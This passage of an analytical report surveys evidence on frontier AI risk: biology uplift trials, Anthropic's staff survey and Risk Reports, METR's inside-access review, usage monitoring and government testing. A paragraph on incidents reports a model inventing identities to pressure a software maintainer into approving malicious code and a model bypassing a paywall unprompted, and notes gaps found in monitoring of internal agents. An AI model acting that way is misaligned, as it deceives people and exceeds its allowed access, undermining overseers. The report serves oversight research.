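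That limits how much the trial can inform a safety decision. Suppose a developer would consider an AI dangerous if it doubled those odds, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it does. The trial would miss a doubling 64% of the time, and would find no significant difference about 95% of the time if there were no effect. By Bayes' rule, a result of "no significant difference" would therefore lower the developer's estimate only from 10% to about 7%. The trial had more power to detect a tripling of the odds (73%), and by the same calculation the estimate would fall to about 3%.

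The trial did change informed opinion, mainly because people had expected much more. Biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. They also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. Although this is only a forecast, it gives developers some idea in advance of what a result would mean.

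Researchers can learn more from each participant by recording how far people get, not only whether they finish. But someone can complete most of the steps and still have nothing usable at the end. Easier tasks would produce more successes, though the cell-growing task was already easier than the researchers had expected, and results on it are weaker evidence about the rest of the process.

### Trials and release dates

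The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. In *Five lessons from an AI-biology trial*, a post about running it, METR (2026) argues that a shortage of skilled organisers is a bigger obstacle than money, since a leading biology benchmark cost even more, an estimated $2.9 million. At the trial's average cost per person, a trial with the 864 people needed to detect a rise from 5% to 10% would cost about $11 million, though some expenses would not grow with the number of participants.

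Finding enough time is harder, because companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and its results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session. RAND's trial ended in January, but its report came out in late May, after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. By the time each trial's results were published, developers had replaced the models it tested with much stronger ones.

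METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to interpret the results of quicker tests. If a trial shows that models with a certain benchmark score give people little help, a developer can rely on that score for the next few months. This works only for decisions a company can reverse. A company can tighten the filters on a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back an open-weight model. The method also needs a benchmark that still separates new models from the ones in the trial.

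Trials with experts are the hardest to run. Experts are closer than novices to Anthropic's current biology threshold, which concerns replacing people so rare that nobody could recruit 79 of them for each group. For Mythos 5, Anthropic gave seven chemists the model and three others only the internet. With groups that small, the difference is statistically significant only if nearly everyone with the model outscores everyone without it.

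Anthropic's most striking result came from a harmless version of the problem, protecting rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with someone skilled in using AI. Two of the three non-specialist pairs produced better plans than any of the specialist pairs, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If the two kinds of pair were equally good, a result at least that favourable to the non-specialists would happen by chance one time in five. All six pairs had the model, so the exercise could not measure how much it had helped them. For that, Anthropic relied on outside experts, who estimated that the plans, which took the pairs 16 hours, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

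## Expert judgement, inside access and monitoring

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of a junior researcher. The model had already passed most of the tests that might have ruled this out, so the company asked 16 of its own staff. Judgements like theirs are now often used where test scores used to be. Developers and governments also rely on outside reviewers who can see company data, on records of how people use the models, and on official testing. Each of these can be assessed by who can see the evidence, who can repeat the measurement, how early it gives warning, and whether it obliges anyone to act.

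### A survey of sixteen people

Most of what outsiders know about the survey comes from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), because Anthropic showed METR the questions. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The most reassuring answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

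Eleven people chose that answer and five did not. Anthropic contacted the five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR (2026) objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a no.

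Fifteen answers of "under 50%" and one missing answer are a weak basis for ruling anything out, because all fifteen respondents could have put the chance at 40%. METR suggested adding an option such as "under 1%" or letting people write in any percentage. The follow-up could also correct mistakes in only one direction, because Anthropic contacted only those whose answers implied more risk. If five of the 16 had misread the question or changed their minds, some of the other eleven may have too.

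METR considered the wording a smaller problem, although the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". It had stronger doubts about whether people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had cut their task time by about 20%, but AI had increased it by 19%.

The respondents also had a conflict of interest, since they worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says outsiders who assess the company must hold no equity in it, a condition few employees of an AI company could meet. But METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure. The staff also knew the job, which few outsiders do. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reacted to the use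 of the survey with "Yikes" but thought Anthropic was right about which safeguards the model needed.

METR reached a similar verdict. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. METR was persuaded by its own testing and by the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. The second reason is sound, but it only becomes available after a release, so it could not have helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model.

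METR also thought the survey set too high a bar. If AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously even if no researcher had lost a job. METR began its review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review did not cover. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it.

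Later decisions have also rested on staff testimony. When Mythos Preview was a bigger jump than expected, Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than AI help. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's admission that this was its most direct evidence and also the part "we are least able to substantiate publicly". For Claude Opus 4.8 in May, Anthropic argued more simply that the model did not go beyond its most capable existing model. Comparing two models is easier than placing one on an absolute scale, but any mistake in assessing the earlier model carries over to the newer one.

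### From fixed thresholds to risk reports

Less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic abolished the threshold that the survey was about. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy implied that it would pause development if it could not apply the safeguards a threshold required. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer implies a pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and most of the demanding measures are now recommendations.

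Two new documents are supposed to make up for this. One is a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as targets rather than hard commitments. The other is a Risk Report, published every three to six months, which explains how a model might cause a catastrophe, what would prevent it and how large the remaining risk is. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Sophie Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, points out that these reports also cover some unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally.

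Anthropic (2026) justified the change partly by arguing that its tests no longer gave strong evidence that the risk was either low or high. Models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, which left it in a "zone of ambiguity". The company had applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies or governments to do the same. It also argued that one company might be unable to provide some of the promised safeguards alone, and that less careful developers could take the lead if it stopped.

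Williams and Freund also argue that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause. They first reacted negatively to version 3.0, mostly because of the pause, but later decided that honesty about what the company would really do is better than a promise it would not keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

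Outsiders seem to have lost a commitment they could partly check. They could have checked whether Anthropic paused, but not easily whether it should have, because that depended on saturated tests and on surveys they could not see. The old policy also let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Still, breaking an explicit promise to pause would have damaged public trust in Anthropic much more than missing a target on a list it wrote itself. The text also keeps changing, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July.

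Anthropic's new policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report is significantly redacted and the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar. Anthropic decides whether the redactions are significant, though it has invited reviewers when the policy did not require them. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing its board, could also have asked for a review of the August report but had not, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

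That August report shows what a reviewer can add. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. One of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public sentence was accurate, but "about two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, and also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

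### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR could make that comparison because Anthropic gave it inside access for work that ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. A team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time people held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, hiring and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In October Anthropic described the arrangement as employee-like access, though it could still decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to unreleased models.

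Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Their main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When the team included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

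Some of this could not have come from a public test, because the index included models that Anthropic had never released, placed on the timeline by the date when most employees could use them. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. The later internal models make that reading much harder to defend.

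Inside access also gives evidence about causes. METR could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as a cause, which outsiders would have suspected first. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. If the pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. At the low end of METR's range, the same share would give 1.24 times.

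Cotra's view that Anthropic has already crossed its July threshold, a doubling of the pace, rests on these results. But the measured speedup could be 1.3 times or 3 times, so it cannot settle whether the pace has more than doubled. Anthropic replaced its old thresholds partly because models had landed in a zone of ambiguity, and the new threshold has one too. METR notes that the benchmarks behind the index are increasingly saturated, which may well widen that zone.

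Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say only that it included important intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. The details about bottlenecks are probably the greatest loss. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, and what happens next depends heavily on whether that is right, but readers can't check it.

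METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is hardly narrower than the 1.1 to 2.9 from the benchmark scores, though the two are not strictly comparable. So the redacted material seems to have made the team more confident that progress had sped up at all, without much narrowing their estimate of how much.

Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check but called the details commercially sensitive. The safety argument for removing them is serious, because publishing them could speed up AI progress that some people already think is too fast. Unfortunately, the same argument applies to nearly all good evidence about the speed of AI research, because whatever explains the acceleration would also help a competitor copy it.

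Readers must also trust METR's independence. Kelvin Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, for the Associated Press, that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

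An earlier review had much less access but no redactions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so there was less for the company to redact. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside four companies, combined access and disclosure somewhat better. Its redactions were unimportant to its conclusions except where noted.

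Cotra (2026) objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field as a whole cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Two fairly easy measures would help. A second team could examine the same confidential material without knowing the first team's answer, which would show how much the conclusion depends on who is judging. Anthropic could also publish the redacted passages after a year or so, when competitors will probably already know the methods in them. Mowshowitz favours the blunter solution of having Congress subpoena the evidence.

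### Signs from everyday use

Companies can also monitor what their models do in ordinary work. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the code its staff contributed in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

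The figure for code has nearly saturated. A rise from 90% to 99% would cut the human share tenfold, but on a chart it would look like progress levelling off. The figure for research has more room to rise and may be the better warning for now. However, whether AI "led" the research is a matter of judgement, and a model doing the rating may overstate AI's role.

Neither share says how much faster research is going. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff put the average gain in their own work from the best internal model at about twelvefold, against METR's estimate of a twofold gain for the company. Both could be right. If AI speeds up a fraction $f$ of the work by a factor $k$ and the rest goes no faster, the overall speed-up is

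$$S=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}.$$

With $k=12$, the whole process doubles in speed when $f$ is about 55%. The other 45% might be waiting for training runs or deciding what to try next.

Thomas Kwa of METR has applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's code. If programming once took half of people's time and the rest is a strict bottleneck, even instant programming could at most double output. Anthropic's code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Either the other work is much less of a bottleneck than this assumes, or most of the extra code is worth less than the old code was. Someone discussing Kwa's argument suggested that programmers now test many more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

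Monitoring for misuse looks at actual harm or attempts at it, so it avoids disputes about whether a test was realistic. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, that used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic says AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The world learned more about AI and hacking from this case than it would have from another few points on Cybench, but only after the attackers had broken into some of their targets. A company can also monitor only what happens on its own servers, and nobody can watch what people do with an open-weight model on their own machines.

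Models have caused incidents without any malicious user. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute found no evidence of harm outside the test. In another case, while working on an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude got round a paywall to fetch vote counts from Georgia, which nobody had asked it to do. Such cases reveal tendencies that a benchmark writer might not have thought to test for.

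A lack of detected incidents is reassuring only to the extent that monitoring would have caught them. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for gaps in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the live system, but METR has not verified this.

Incidents do seem to change how companies act. Cotra writes that after a series of incidents in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. No rule required them to slow down, so they can speed up again whenever they like.

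### Testing by governments

Governments could in principle fix some of these problems, because an agency can see confidential evidence without competing for customers. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. In October the legal site Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system.

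Outsiders know little about how the framework works. The news site The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Readers of METR's study are better off, because they at least know its conclusion, the reviewers' doubts and what sort of evidence is missing. A government test may still prevent a dangerous release if its results stay secret, but researchers and the public can't use it to learn how capable AI is.

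The UK AI Security Institute has been much more open. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks at about 50%, up from roughly 10% in early 2024. The institute tests models from several companies, so its trends don't depend on which benchmarks a developer chooses to publish at launch. But the report describes the field as a whole and comes out too rarely to guide the release of any one model. The institute also depends on the companies' cooperation and cannot block a release.

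According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Congress is considering whether to turn such promises into law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Neither had become law by early December.

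The table applies the four questions to each kind of evidence, with a public benchmark for comparison.

| Evidence | Who can see it | Who can repeat it | How early it warns | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | anyone | anyone with access to the model | early, until it saturates | nobody, unless a policy or law refers to it |
| Staff survey | the company and invited reviewers | only the company | before release | nobody |
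| Risk Report | everyone, apart from redactions | reviewers can check the reasoning | every three to six months | Anthropic must publish it but need not pause |
| Evaluators inside a company | the evaluators, while the public gets their conclusions | another team, if the company agrees | possibly before release | nobody |
| Use and incidents | mainly the company | hardly anyone | usually once the ability is in use | nobody, though companies have reacted |
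| US government testing | the government and the company | the government | up to 30 days before release | nobody formally, but export controls can force a withdrawal |

Public benchmarks answer the first two questions far better than anything that has replaced them. Evaluators inside a company have the best chance of giving an early warning, because they can learn about a model while only its makers are using it. They would be far more useful if their findings could trigger action. The SAFE AI Act would make that possible by letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The news site Transformer reported in December that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be 32 times as long by then.
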